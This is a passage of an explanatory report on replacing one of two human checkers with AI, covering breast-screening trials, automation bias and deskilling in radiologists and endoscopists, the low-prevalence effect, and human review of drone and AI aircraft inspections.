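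By these figures, about 42,600 second readings of low-risk images found one cancer, while about 13,000 second readings of the rest found 11. A radiologist would clearly find more cancers per hour by reading the second group. The study is much less precise about how many cancers a programme would miss by skipping the low-risk second readings. One in 12 is 8%, but with so few cases the true share could be several times higher or close to zero.

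### A fault that takes years to appear

Suppose the AI gives a low score to an image with a visible tumour and the radiologist passes it too. Nobody records a disagreement or orders a biopsy, and the day's figures look normal. The error is discovered if the woman finds a lump, perhaps a year later. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are therefore the key measure of missed cancers, because they reveal errors that both the AI and the radiologist made.

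Not every interval cancer is a screening error, since some tumours grow quickly or cannot be seen on the earlier image. In a Swiss review of 119 cases, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists judged that screening had potentially missed 31% and could see nothing in the other 69% even in retrospect. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* classed 17% of 46 cases as clear misses and put many more in doubtful categories. A programme therefore has to look for a rise above the normal rate of interval cancers, which takes time to establish.

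If a service installed new scanner software on 1 January 2027 and the AI then began to miss some tumours it used to flag, a woman screened that month could develop an interval cancer at any time until January 2029. MASAI allowed another six months for cases to reach the cancer registry, so the full count for that first month would be ready in July 2029. By then, a service that screens 50,000 women a year would have screened about 125,000 with the fault in place.

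Some cases would appear earlier, but they would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. At the rate in MASAI's AI group, the women screened in any one month would normally have six or seven interval cancers over two years, so two or three more would not cause concern.

The trial had a similar delay. The first women joined in April 2021, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. They apply to version 1.7.0 of a commercial product, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* notes that companies update such products regularly. The updates may well be improvements, but a programme that insists on interval cancer data for its current version will usually have replaced that version by the time the data arrive.

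Changes to scanners are a practical problem too. The GEMINI team paused changes to the imaging machines during the study because earlier work had indicated that such changes could affect the AI. Even so, the AI flagged 14.6% of women for recall, compared with 13.0% in older images from the same site. One possible cause is a new version of the machines' software, installed before the study began. The vendor recommended recalibrating the AI, but time and governance constraints prevented this. In a study of breast ultrasound, *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning models*, some models performed well with updated imaging software and others performed poorly.

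Faults that change the overall figures show up much sooner. When Google's system ran in the background at 12 London screening sites, the researchers saw within two weeks that it was recalling more women than planned. They adjusted the threshold, but its recall rate stayed higher than the human readers'. A sudden drop in recalls, or in cancers found per 1,000 women, would also show up within weeks or months.

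A fault confined to one kind of cancer could leave these totals almost unchanged. In MASAI, screening with AI found more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40). This difference may well be due to chance. But lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram and are more likely than most to become interval cancers, so a real weakness in detecting them could go unnoticed for a long time if overall results were good.

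The remaining radiologist is the quickest protection against such a fault, provided that they still judge the image for themselves. Without a radiologist, hospitals need another check. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence in the United Kingdom* warns that hospitals can no longer audit discrepancies between radiologists if no radiologist reports the images, and suggests that radiologists read a random selection of those the AI has called normal. For scanner changes, de Vries and colleagues suggest using realistic breast phantoms (artificial breasts made for testing). A phantom with known abnormalities would work like a seeded fault. Staff could scan it before and after an update and compare the AI's scores the same day, although it would test only the kinds of tumour built into it.

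### From trial conditions to routine use

The MASAI trial reduced the number of readings under unusually good conditions. At least one radiologist read every woman's images, and 14 of the 16 readers had more than five years' experience. They did a lot to keep the AI's mistakes from reaching patients. The AI marked about 1% of examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false, and they recalled only 38.9%. AJMC (2026) lists less experienced readers as one reason results could differ elsewhere.

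The readers also kept practising without AI in about half their sessions, because they rolled a die before each one to decide whether to read for the AI group or the double-reading group. A programme that uses AI for everyone would give readers no such practice. Its first readers would have skills from before the change, as the first operators of Bainbridge's automated plants did, but later readers would not. MASAI covered a single round of screening, so it could not test what happens once readers lack those skills.

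Radiologists were also available to take over when the AI failed, and they gave ordinary double reading to 342 examinations that software failures prevented it from analysing. GEMINI had a bigger failure, in which an old coding error kept 29% of women's images from reaching the AI. Nobody's care suffered, because two radiologists were reading everything anyway. A service that had cut its readings as far as MASAI did would need about 23% more readings to cover a failure of that size, and about 80% more if the AI stopped altogether. It could postpone some of the work, but that would delay diagnoses.

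The gains can persist in routine use, as they have in Denmark's Capital Region, where the screening programme already uses AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading work fell by a third. A comparison over time is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because other things may also have changed. But the improvement is large and agrees with the Swedish result.

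The evidence on monitoring is less reassuring. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes the monitoring of AI in radiology as often manual, reactive and ad hoc, and much of it as dependent on informal feedback from users or reports of harm. Elhakim said in RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy* that work to introduce AI was under way in Southern Denmark, where the simulations came from, and that research on monitoring would "potentially" follow. The GEMINI team has a firmer plan and will track interval cancers through the screening centre's standard audit.

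Staff shortages make these cuts different from the layoffs at Meta. O'Hare puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 29%, or almost 2,000 people, and says it could reach 39% by 2029. Much of the time saved would make up for posts that hospitals cannot fill. Deborah Cunningham, a radiologist who worked on the NHS evaluation, expects her colleagues to spend the time saved on tasks such as needle biopsies. They would still be in the building if the AI failed, though busy with other patients. Insisting on two radiologists could also lead to missed cancers where the alternative to AI is a long wait or a rushed reading.

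Services will still have to decide how to share out the remaining readings. If readings fell by 44% and the same radiologists shared them, one who used to read 5,000 examinations a year would read about 2,800 and get less practice. If a few specialists did all the reading, they would stay in practice, but the service would have fewer people to call on when the AI broke down. In the Danish simulation, the AI was a good replacement for the less experienced reader but a poorer one for the expert, which is another reason to choose the specialists carefully.

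## How well the remaining doctor catches the AI's errors

In the Swedish screening trial, at least one radiologist read every woman's images, so in principle a person checked all of the AI's work. The usefulness of that check depends on how the radiologist reacts when the AI is wrong. The trial's totals can't show this because they combine what the radiologist and the AI found. Other researchers have tested it directly by selecting cases that the AI got wrong and observing how doctors handle them.

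### Wrong advice about mammograms

In the best-known experiment, run in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings on breast images. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the radiologists saw a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results for three levels of experience.

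| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The danger to patients is probably smaller than the experiment suggests, because a wrong category does not always change a woman's care, and a screening product that was wrong 30% of the time would not stay in use for long.

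*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial product, and the full study appeared in *Radiology* that July. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with an AI that marked suspicious areas and scored each one. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 cases without cancer in which it marked an area as suspicious.

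On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% when they had the AI's help. For a typical reader, that meant finding five or six of these cancers instead of about ten.

The AI's advice reduced false alarms on the cases it had wrongly marked. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom a reader correctly clears, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, none with a score above 35%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read the mammogram without the AI, but only two did when they saw the marks, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

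With AI, the readers wanted to recall fewer women in both groups of cases. Everyone read with AI second, so the study cannot fully separate deference to the AI from a general reluctance to recall in the second round, which could have produced part of both results on its own. Taib, whom Hall (2026) quotes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, attributes the misses to reduced search effort. Eye-tracking showed only slightly less searching, with 0.44 fixations a second on these cancers, down from 0.47. Detection fell far more, by nearly half, so some readers may have looked at the tumour and decided not to recall the woman. The study was also small and covered one product, and its readers had little experience of working with AI.

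The 32-point drop applies only to cancers that the AI misses. Suppose an AI misses ten of every 100 cancers that a radiologist could see. At the rates Taib and colleagues found, the radiologist would miss about three more of those ten when reading with the AI than when reading alone. The AI would make up for this if it helped the radiologist find four more of the other 90.

Other studies suggest that AI often improves how radiologists read mammograms. In a study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, covered in *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025), readers with AI were slightly better overall at telling cancers from normal cases and looked longer at the areas that contained tumours. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports a larger gain in everyday practice. With AI, 60 general radiologists detected 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations,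 up from 3.76, which put them level with breast specialists.

In that workflow, a breast specialist looked again at any case that the AI found suspicious and the first radiologist had cleared. This catches the radiologist's misses, but a tumour that the AI missed gets no second look. The researchers had no data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so they could not tell how many tumours the AI missed. An AI can therefore improve a radiologist's results while making the radiologist a weaker check on the AI.

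### When errors become rare

A better AI also makes its checker's job harder, because its errors are rarer and people miss a larger share of what they're looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did and 30% when one in 100 did. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) gives these figures and the usual explanation, that people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before reporting a target.

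Experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months, which kept cancers at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing they were in a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% missed in the clinic. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those tumours were clearly visible.

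The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Radiologists in the laboratory had no patients waiting and knew they were being tested. But Evans and colleagues point out that people should, if anything, try harder when they believe the patients are real, and the result matches the laboratory pattern.

Someone who checks an AI is looking for its mistakes, which are rare. In the Norwegian data, cancers detected by radiologists were about 40 times rarer than usual among the examinations the AI scored lowest. Evans and colleagues did not test cancer rates nearly that low, so the catch rate in such images could be well below 70%. The effect should reverse in the images with the highest scores, where cancers are much more common.

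Naito's argument that checkers catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves therefore has good experimental support, but the drop is seldom large enough to cancel the improvement. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and cuts its error rate from 10% to 1%, and its checkers miss errors at the rates in Wolfe's experiment.

| AI error rate | Errors made | Share missed by checkers | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
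|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 840 | 160 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 70 | 30 |

The checkers catch a smaller share of errors, but the number that escape still falls by four-fifths. The low-prevalence effect matters more when the AI improves only a little and the organisation counts on its reviewers to catch the same share as before. The effect also makes checking look less worthwhile, since reviewers now make a twelfth as many corrections in the same hours.

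Trust in the AI also makes its errors harder to catch. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more of a machine's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on automation as it gets better, but by less than its reliability would justify. Someone can therefore overrule a good AI too often and still fail to notice when it is wrong.

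### Detection without AI, before and after

The mammography experiments tested readers who had learned their job without AI. The best-known evidence on what happens after routine use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. They looked only at examinations done without AI. Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

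A drop of six percentage points is large. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in 39 more patients in the second group. A simple calculation puts the 95% range for the drop at about 1.5 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true drop could be quite small.

The main objection is that the study was observational and compared two different periods. If the later patients were younger or healthier, doctors would have found fewer adenomas without any loss of skill. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found lower odds of detection (an odds ratio of 0.69), but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. The Hospitalist, a medical news magazine, reports that after the AI arrived, the centres decided at random which examinations would use it, so doctors could not have saved it for difficult or easy patients.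 But the finding comes from comparing patients seen before the AI arrived with patients seen after, and they were not randomly assigned to those periods.

Detection fell most in centres that had started with the highest rates. This surprised the researchers, who took it as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. Chance could also explain it, because a centre with an unusually high rate in one period has probably had some luck, and its rate will tend to fall in the next period whatever equipment it uses.

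Even if the drop is real, it may come more from reduced effort than from lost skill. Doctors used to a machine pointing out polyps may look less carefully without it, and they might recover quickly once they knew it was permanently gone. But a hospital whose AI has just failed would see the same drop in the first weeks either way.

Not every study that followed doctors using AI has found such a decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, published in June 2026, still described the evidence on whether doctors improve or lose skill as scarce. Training with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI did better on quality measures when they later worked independently than doctors who trained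 without it. The study compared only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the result.

Skill loss is a reasonable worry on this evidence, but it is considerably less certain than automation bias. Doctors who find fewer adenomas when working without AI would presumably also find fewer of those the AI overlooks, though none of these colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors catch an AI's mistakes.

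### What another reviewer adds

If one reviewer is a weak check, an organisation might add another. How much that helps depends on whether the new reviewer makes different mistakes from the AI. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, writes the chance that an error escapes as

P = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where b is the chance that the AI makes an error in a given case, t is the chance that the checker misses it, and E means the average over all cases. People who multiply the two averages are assuming that the last term, the covariance, is zero. It is positive when the same cases are hard for both.

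For example, suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard. The AI errs in 1% of easy cases and 9% of hard ones, and the checker misses 10% of errors in easy cases and 50% in hard ones. Multiplying the averages, 5% and 30%, gives an estimate that 1.5% of cases will end in an uncaught error. The true figure is 2.3%, because most of the AI's errors are in the cases where the checker is most likely to miss them.

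Seeing the AI's answer first makes this worse, because the checker becomes more likely to miss the errors that the AI makes. Results from Taib and colleagues roughly show how large the effect is. The table covers 100 hypothetical cancers that the AI has missed. It assumes that the programme recalls a woman if any reviewer is suspicious, and that reviewers who work in the same way miss cancers independently of one another.

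| Reviewers | Cancers found, out of 100 that the AI missed |
|---|---|
| One who sees the AI's marks | 39 |
| Two who see the AI's marks | 63 |
| Three who see the AI's marks | 77 |
| One who reads without AI | 71 |
| Two who read without AI | 92 |

On these figures, two reviewers who see the AI's marks find fewer of its misses than one who doesn't. Several such reviewers would probably do even worse than the table suggests, because the same marks would mislead them all. The figures come from only ten readers and a very unusual set of cases, so they can't reliably predict results at any hospital. But they show that the number of people checking each decision can be a misleading measure of safety, since three reviewers who see the AI's marks may give only slightly more protection than one independent reader.

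Reading independently of the AI has drawbacks. The readers in that study raised more false alarms without AI, and someone who never sees the AI's marks cannot benefit from the cancers it finds. Programmes that use AI in place of one of two readers can keep the radiologist's judgement independent and still benefit from the AI's detections, if the radiologist reads without seeing the AI's opinion and a third person settles disagreements.

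The number of errors caught also depends on how reviewers' opinions are combined. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person is independently right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Voting therefore reduces errors on cases that most reviewers tend to get right, but increases them on cases that most tend to get wrong. If any single reviewer can raise the alarm, adding a reviewer cannot increase the misses, although false alarms will rise.

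### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to have people record a judgement before they see the AI's. Kunar tested this with 20 students, who searched 1,000 mammograms under each of two conditions. One in ten mammograms contained a tumour. When software marked suspicious areas from the start, the students missed 29% of the tumours. When they answered before seeing the marks and then answered again, they missed 21%, without raising more false alarms.

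Nearly all of the benefit of answering first came from mammograms on which the software had marked the wrong place. When the software missed a tumour and marked nothing, answering first made no clear difference, and this is the kind of miss that made the NHS readers less accurate. When the software correctly marked a tumour, students who had already answered missed 11% of the tumours, while those who saw the mark at once missed 6%, probably because some students stuck to their first answer. Kunar suggests sending disagreements between the reader and the software to a third person.

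The students had no medical training and spent little more than a second on their first look, so radiologists may benefit more or less than they did. Kunar also cites eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people searched less of the image on their first look when they knew the software's marks would follow. Recording a first judgement may therefore help less if doctors put less effort into it. Making the AI optional does not solve the problem, because in another of Kunar's experiments students consulted it on only 34% of mammograms and missed more tumours than when the marks appeared automatically.

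Hospitals can also show doctors why the AI reached its answer, or how reliable that answer is likely to be. Human-AI Coevolution's *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation* summarises a simulation in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Automation bias occurred in 36.1% of those cases, and in about 17% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image behind its answer. Hall's *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (2026) describes a system that shows radiologists how reliable each AI reading is. Its reported sensitivity of 93% is encouraging, but it measures accuracy and does not by itself show that doctors overruled more wrong answers.

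Better displays can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found this when it tested a new screen that listed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions, although people checking the agent's work did find errors faster. Showing people a system's errors during training may work better. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites research in which people trained this way checked the system's later output more.

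There is little evidence that regular practice without AI works as a remedy for skill loss, though it is an obvious one to try. The Polish doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without AI after 2021, and their unaided detection still fell. They may have had too little practice, practice alone may not prevent the decline, or the decline may have had a cause other than lost skill. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to different amounts of unaided work would help settle this.

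Seeded faults have been tested more, and they have worked better for measuring checkers' performance than for keeping checkers alert. The experiment by Evans and colleagues was in effect a large seeding exercise, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The researchers suggested using the method for routine audits. The radiologists found 35 of the 50 planted cancers, which implies a catch rate between 57% and 83%, a usable figure for the department. But each radiologist saw only three or four of the planted cancers, far too few to judge anyone individually. Ghanem proposes a further test that compares how often a checker misses the machine's errors with how often the same checker misses errors from other sources. If the first figure is much higher, an ordinary seeding test will overstate the protection the checker provides.

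Planting many more faults can counter the low-prevalence effect by making targets common. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested whether one reader who saw many planted targets could do better than two readers who saw none, for the same total work. They used volunteers and artificial images, and raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The single readers found more targets but also raised more false alarms. They were more willing to say yes, but not clearly better at telling targets from harmless shapes, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of common targets with feedback were the only remedy of several that worked, but these also increased false alarms.

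Epping and colleagues found a way to avoid this trade-off. In a field experiment, 290 users of a medical labelling app judged images of blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. A third of the images had known answers, and users got feedback on those. When nine users voted yes or no on each image, they missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When other users gave probabilities, which the researchers corrected for the bias revealed by the images with known answers, misses fell to about 9%, with only about 3% false alarms. This is the most impressive result among these remedies, but the method still needed nine people per image, and an organisation that has just cut its reviewers is unlikely to have that many.

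Hospitals can also test the AI without relying on anyone's vigilance. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each institution regularly run its AI on a separate set of local cases with known outcomes. This could reveal that the AI had got worse after a software update, though it would not help a doctor catch an error in the case at hand.

### Moderators, support agents and mechanics

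Psychologists have found the low-prevalence effect in students, radiologists and airport baggage screeners, so it very likely applies to other people who search for rare faults. Automation bias also appears in many kinds of work. The size of each effect is much less likely to carry over from one setting to another, because it depends on the task, how often the machine is wrong and what other evidence the checker has.

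Content moderators are probably the closest to radiologists, since they make long series of quick judgements. Moderators who review posts flagged by software find many violations, so rarity is not much of a problem for them. It is more of a problem for people who measure prevalence. On YouTube, for example, about 0.2% of sampled views are of videos that break its rules. If reviewers missed 30% of those violations, as the radiologists did with cancers in the clinic, they would measure a true rate of 0.26% as 0.18%. YouTube could still detect a rise or fall, as long as the share its reviewers missed stayed the same.

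For support agents who approve an AI's draft replies, the difficulty is that a wrong answer about a refund can read as well as a right one. The closest evidence is from *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, but their success at finding defects varied a lot, so asking reviewers whether they feel in control is a poor way to estimate what share of errors they catch. Support agents do have one advantage over radiologists, because customers may write back the same day to say that the answer was wrong.

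Checking can also be dispiriting. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. People who feel that way may leave or stop trying, and a short experiment would not show either.

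The medical results apply less closely to mechanics. An inspector who knows that a trusted colleague has already approved a repair is in much the same position as a radiologist who has seen a low score, and serious faults are rare in both jobs. But an inspector can often measure a part as well as look at it, and the inspector's expectations don't change the reading on a gauge.

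## Aircraft maintenance, where some work must be checked by a second person

The law requires a second person to check some of a mechanic's work, a protection that moderators and support agents lack. An airline cannot drop this check just because its mechanics or software rarely make mistakes. But the rules cover only certain tasks, and most of the inspections that drones and AI have begun to change seem to fall outside them.

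### From the mechanic to the walk-around

A mechanic who replaces an aeroplane's rudder cable and connects it the wrong way round may notice the mistake while testing the rudder. If not, an independent inspector may catch it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Annex II* (2016) advises the inspector to look at every part the mechanic disconnected or disturbed, move the controls through their full range, and confirm that they work in the right direction. The inspector needs training and experience in that particular inspection.

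Next, authorised staff issue a certificate of release to service, which allows the aircraft to fly again. Under the rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), they must verify that the organisation has done all the ordered work properly and that there are "no known non-compliances which endanger flight safety". This step is good at catching unfinished work but much less likely to reveal a defect that everyone has missed, because a missed defect is not a known non-compliance.

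Finally, the pilot or another qualified person walks round the aircraft before the flight. EASA does not require a maintenance organisation to do this check. From the ground, the person may spot an open panel, but not a crossed cable behind a closed one, and will see little of the top of the fuselage.

### Work that needs a further check

US airlines must list in their manuals the work that needs a "required inspection", which must be done by someone other than the person who did the work. *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, a part of the US federal regulations published online in the eCFR, requires the list to include at least any work that could cause "a failure, malfunction, or defect endangering the safe operation of the aircraft" if done badly or with the wrong parts.

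The same rules place inspectors in a separate inspection unit. Only that unit's supervisors, or a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance, can overrule an inspector's decision. A maintenance supervisor with a late aircraft therefore cannot approve a repair that the inspector has rejected.

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* (2014) requires "an error-capturing method" after "any critical maintenance task". It defines such a task as one that assembles or disturbs part of an aircraft, engine or propeller, where an error could directly endanger the flight. In its guidance, EASA tells organisations to consider work on flight controls, autopilots, engines, propellers and rotors. According to EASA's *Critical maintenance tasks* (2013), the aim is to catch errors before release to service.

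Europe is less strict than the US about who checks the work. EASA calls independent inspection "one possible" method, as does the UK CAA's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*. Other methods include functional tests and rigging checks. This flexibility is not necessarily a weakness, because a good test can catch an error that a second person would miss, but the European rule does not guarantee that a second person will check every critical task.

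Neither rule requires a second person for work that could not endanger the aircraft, such as mending a tray table. The rules also poorly cover ordinary searches for damage. *Autonomous Drone Assisted Aircraft Inspections* (Mighty, 2023), an MIT thesis based on work at Boeing, describes one such search, the general visual inspection, in which someone looks for obvious damage from within touching distance. This is not a critical task under the European definition, because looking at an aircraft does not assemble or disturb anything. A US airline could add it to its list, but the US rule seems to be written mainly for repairs and installations. If the inspector misses a crack, there may be no one assigned to look for it again until the next scheduled check. The lightest of these checks come every 300 to 600 flight hours.

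Regulators also try to stop one person from making the same mistake twice. US airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft on routes far from an airport generally may not service the same critical system on both engines during one visit. If they cannot avoid it, they must use a different technician for each engine or have a second qualified person directly supervise the work. In either case, they must then test the work. Otherwise, a technician who misunderstands how to fit a seal could disable both engines. An AI that checks every photograph of an aircraft creates a similar risk, because it may overlook the same kind of crack on both wings.

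### A drone inspection, step by step

In Mighty's process, the team first checks the hangar's lighting and looks for obstacles. It then selects a task card, which gives the instructions for one inspection, and the matching flight route. The drone flies the route by itself and takes a photograph at each planned point. A pilot stands ready to take over, a safety operator watches for collisions, and a third person checks the quality of the images.

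A defect can go unnoticed if an inspection drone never photographs it. In *Hazard analysis of aircraft inspection by drone assistant system using STPA*, Khail, Vidalie and Chopart (2025) studied a drone designed to help pilots with the pre-flight inspection. Khail and Vidalie work for Airbus Protect, a safety consultancy owned by Airbus. The study used STPA, a method for finding ways a system can cause harm even when every component works as designed. It identified 85 unsafe control actions and 327 scenarios that could lead to a loss, including collisions and wrong or incomplete inspection results. These counts do not show how likely any scenario is, and the study did not measure how many defects the drone finds.

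In one scenario, the drone follows an outdated flight plan. In another, the control desk ignores the operator's validation and sends the drone a wrong plan. The team found that the desk lacked an interlock, a safeguard that would make it wait for validation. If the wrong route leaves out part of a wing, a reviewer can study every photograph carefully and still miss a crack there. Mighty recommends giving reviewers a map of where each image was taken, which would make such a gap easier to spot.

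Software then searches the photographs for defects. Mighty's model, trained on 2,000 inspection images, laid a grid over each photograph and coloured squares yellow or red according to its confidence score for damage. It left squares scoring below 50% unmarked to reduce clutter, so a crack scored at 45% looked the same as clean metal.

An inspector looks at every photograph, whether or not the software has marked it. If in doubt, the inspector can enlarge the image, send it to a specialist, or go back to the aircraft. The inspector then submits a report, mechanics repair and test whatever is on it, and authorised staff release the aircraft. A mechanic working nearby may notice a defect missing from the report, but only by chance.

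### How many defects people found

Mighty had inspectors examine two aircraft in the usual way, while others worked from drone photographs without AI.

| | Found by hand | Found in photographs | Found by either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First aircraft | 13 | 21 | 23 |
| Second aircraft | 16 | 10 | 19 |

The last column leaves out defects that both inspectors missed, but the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many there were. On the first aircraft, both methods found the same 11 defects (13 + 21 − 23). The photographs showed 11 of the 13 defects found by hand, or 85%, while the hand inspection found 11 of the 21 seen in photographs, or 52%. On the second aircraft, the photographs showed 44% of the defects found by hand, while the hand inspection found 70% of those seen in photographs. If the two methods miss defects independently, both missed about two defects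 on the first aircraft and four on the second. The true numbers would be higher if some defects are hard to find with either method.

The photographs worked well for inspecting the tail fin and the top of the fuselage, which inspectors otherwise need lifts to reach. They worked less well for finding missing or badly fitted fasteners and covers. The second aircraft was also dirty, and inspectors looking at a screen could not touch a mark to check whether it was a scratch, as they could when standing beside the aircraft. Mighty adds that inspectors had little training in the new method, so their results might improve with practice.

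Two more inspectors reviewed the first aircraft's photographs with the AI's marks on them. The AI had missed seven defects and raised eight false alarms. One inspector found two of the missed defects and rejected three of the false alarms; the other found three and rejected one. The inspector who used the photographs without AI had found 21 of the 23 known defects. If the AI's seven misses were among those 23, that inspector must have found at least five of them.

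This pattern is consistent with automation bias and with Taib and colleagues' results from mammogram readers. But the evidence comes from three people and one aircraft, and one of the three may simply have been better at the job. The two who used the AI had never worked with such software and were unfamiliar with false positives and false negatives. The model was also trained mainly on aircraft painted in a single colour, and this aircraft had several. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes. Mighty recommends showing inspectors the AI's marks only after they have recorded their own findings, much as Kunar did with students.

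Mighty calculated that inspecting the second aircraft took 7.61 working hours with the drone, compared with 23.94 using the standard task cards, a saving of 68%. However, the drone's photographs revealed only ten defects on this aircraft, while the hand inspection found 16. The 7.61 hours also exclude the third flight team member whom Mighty recommends. Including that person would still leave a saving of about 57%.

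### What regulators have approved

Regulators have accepted drones mainly as a way to take the photographs. According to Aviation Week's *Aircraft Inspections With Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted Delta Air Lines' programme in early 2024, after Delta compared drone inspections with traditional ones across different shifts, technicians and aircraft. Delta can use drones on its Airbus and Boeing aircraft at bases in Atlanta, Detroit and Minneapolis. The FAA has also authorised United Airlines to use them for what it calls conditional inspections. In Switzerland, Jet Aviation can use drones for general visual inspections and to look for lightning damage.

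Aircraft manufacturers offer another route to approval. Airbus has approved drones from Mainblades and Donecle, and Boeing has added them to its 737 maintenance manual. Aviation Week's *JAL Begins Testing Donecle Drones For Aircraft Inspections* reports that Japan Airlines is testing Donecle's drones and may eventually use drones to inspect for lightning strikes and check paint.

Mainblades' chief executive, Dejan Borota, told Aviation Week that the approvals in force in 2025 still required a person to view every image. Delta's maintenance team reviews all its photographs. Some Mainblades customers already use AI to speed up their review. Users spend an average of 20 to 30 seconds on each photograph, and Mainblades hopes AI can bring this below ten.

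Donecle's chief executive, Matthieu Claybrough, wants to go further. He expects AI to be better than people at finding small cracks and lightning strikes, while technicians are better at noticing unusual damage. He would have them work together at first, then let the AI clear perhaps 500 "easy" images out of 1,000. At 25 seconds each, that would save about three and a half hours per aircraft. But if nobody looked at the cleared images, the airline would lose its easiest way to find what the AI had missed, just as a screening programme does when AI clears mammograms alone. Claybrough did not expect AI to qualify to complete whole task cards until about 2028.

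Singapore's aviation authority says that anyone who wants to use AI this way would have to show results at least similar to an engineer's. Inspections inside an engine may take longer to automate. Aviation Week's *Airlines Mull AI's Potential, Limits For MRO*, an account of a 2026 conference, reports that the aviation investor Stephen Snyder gave these inspections as an example of work that regulators may not yet be comfortable handing to AI.

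### A shortage of technicians

Airlines and repair companies have too few technicians. McKinsey's *Addressing the shortage of aviation maintenance technicians* estimates that the world could be about 22,000 short by the end of 2026 and 60,000 short by 2029, roughly 20% below what the industry needs. McKinsey attributes the shortage to early retirements and job cuts at the start of the pandemic, weaker recruitment, and the loss of staff to better-paid industries. In the US, hourly pay has risen by more than 20% since 2019, which is good evidence that employers are struggling to hire.

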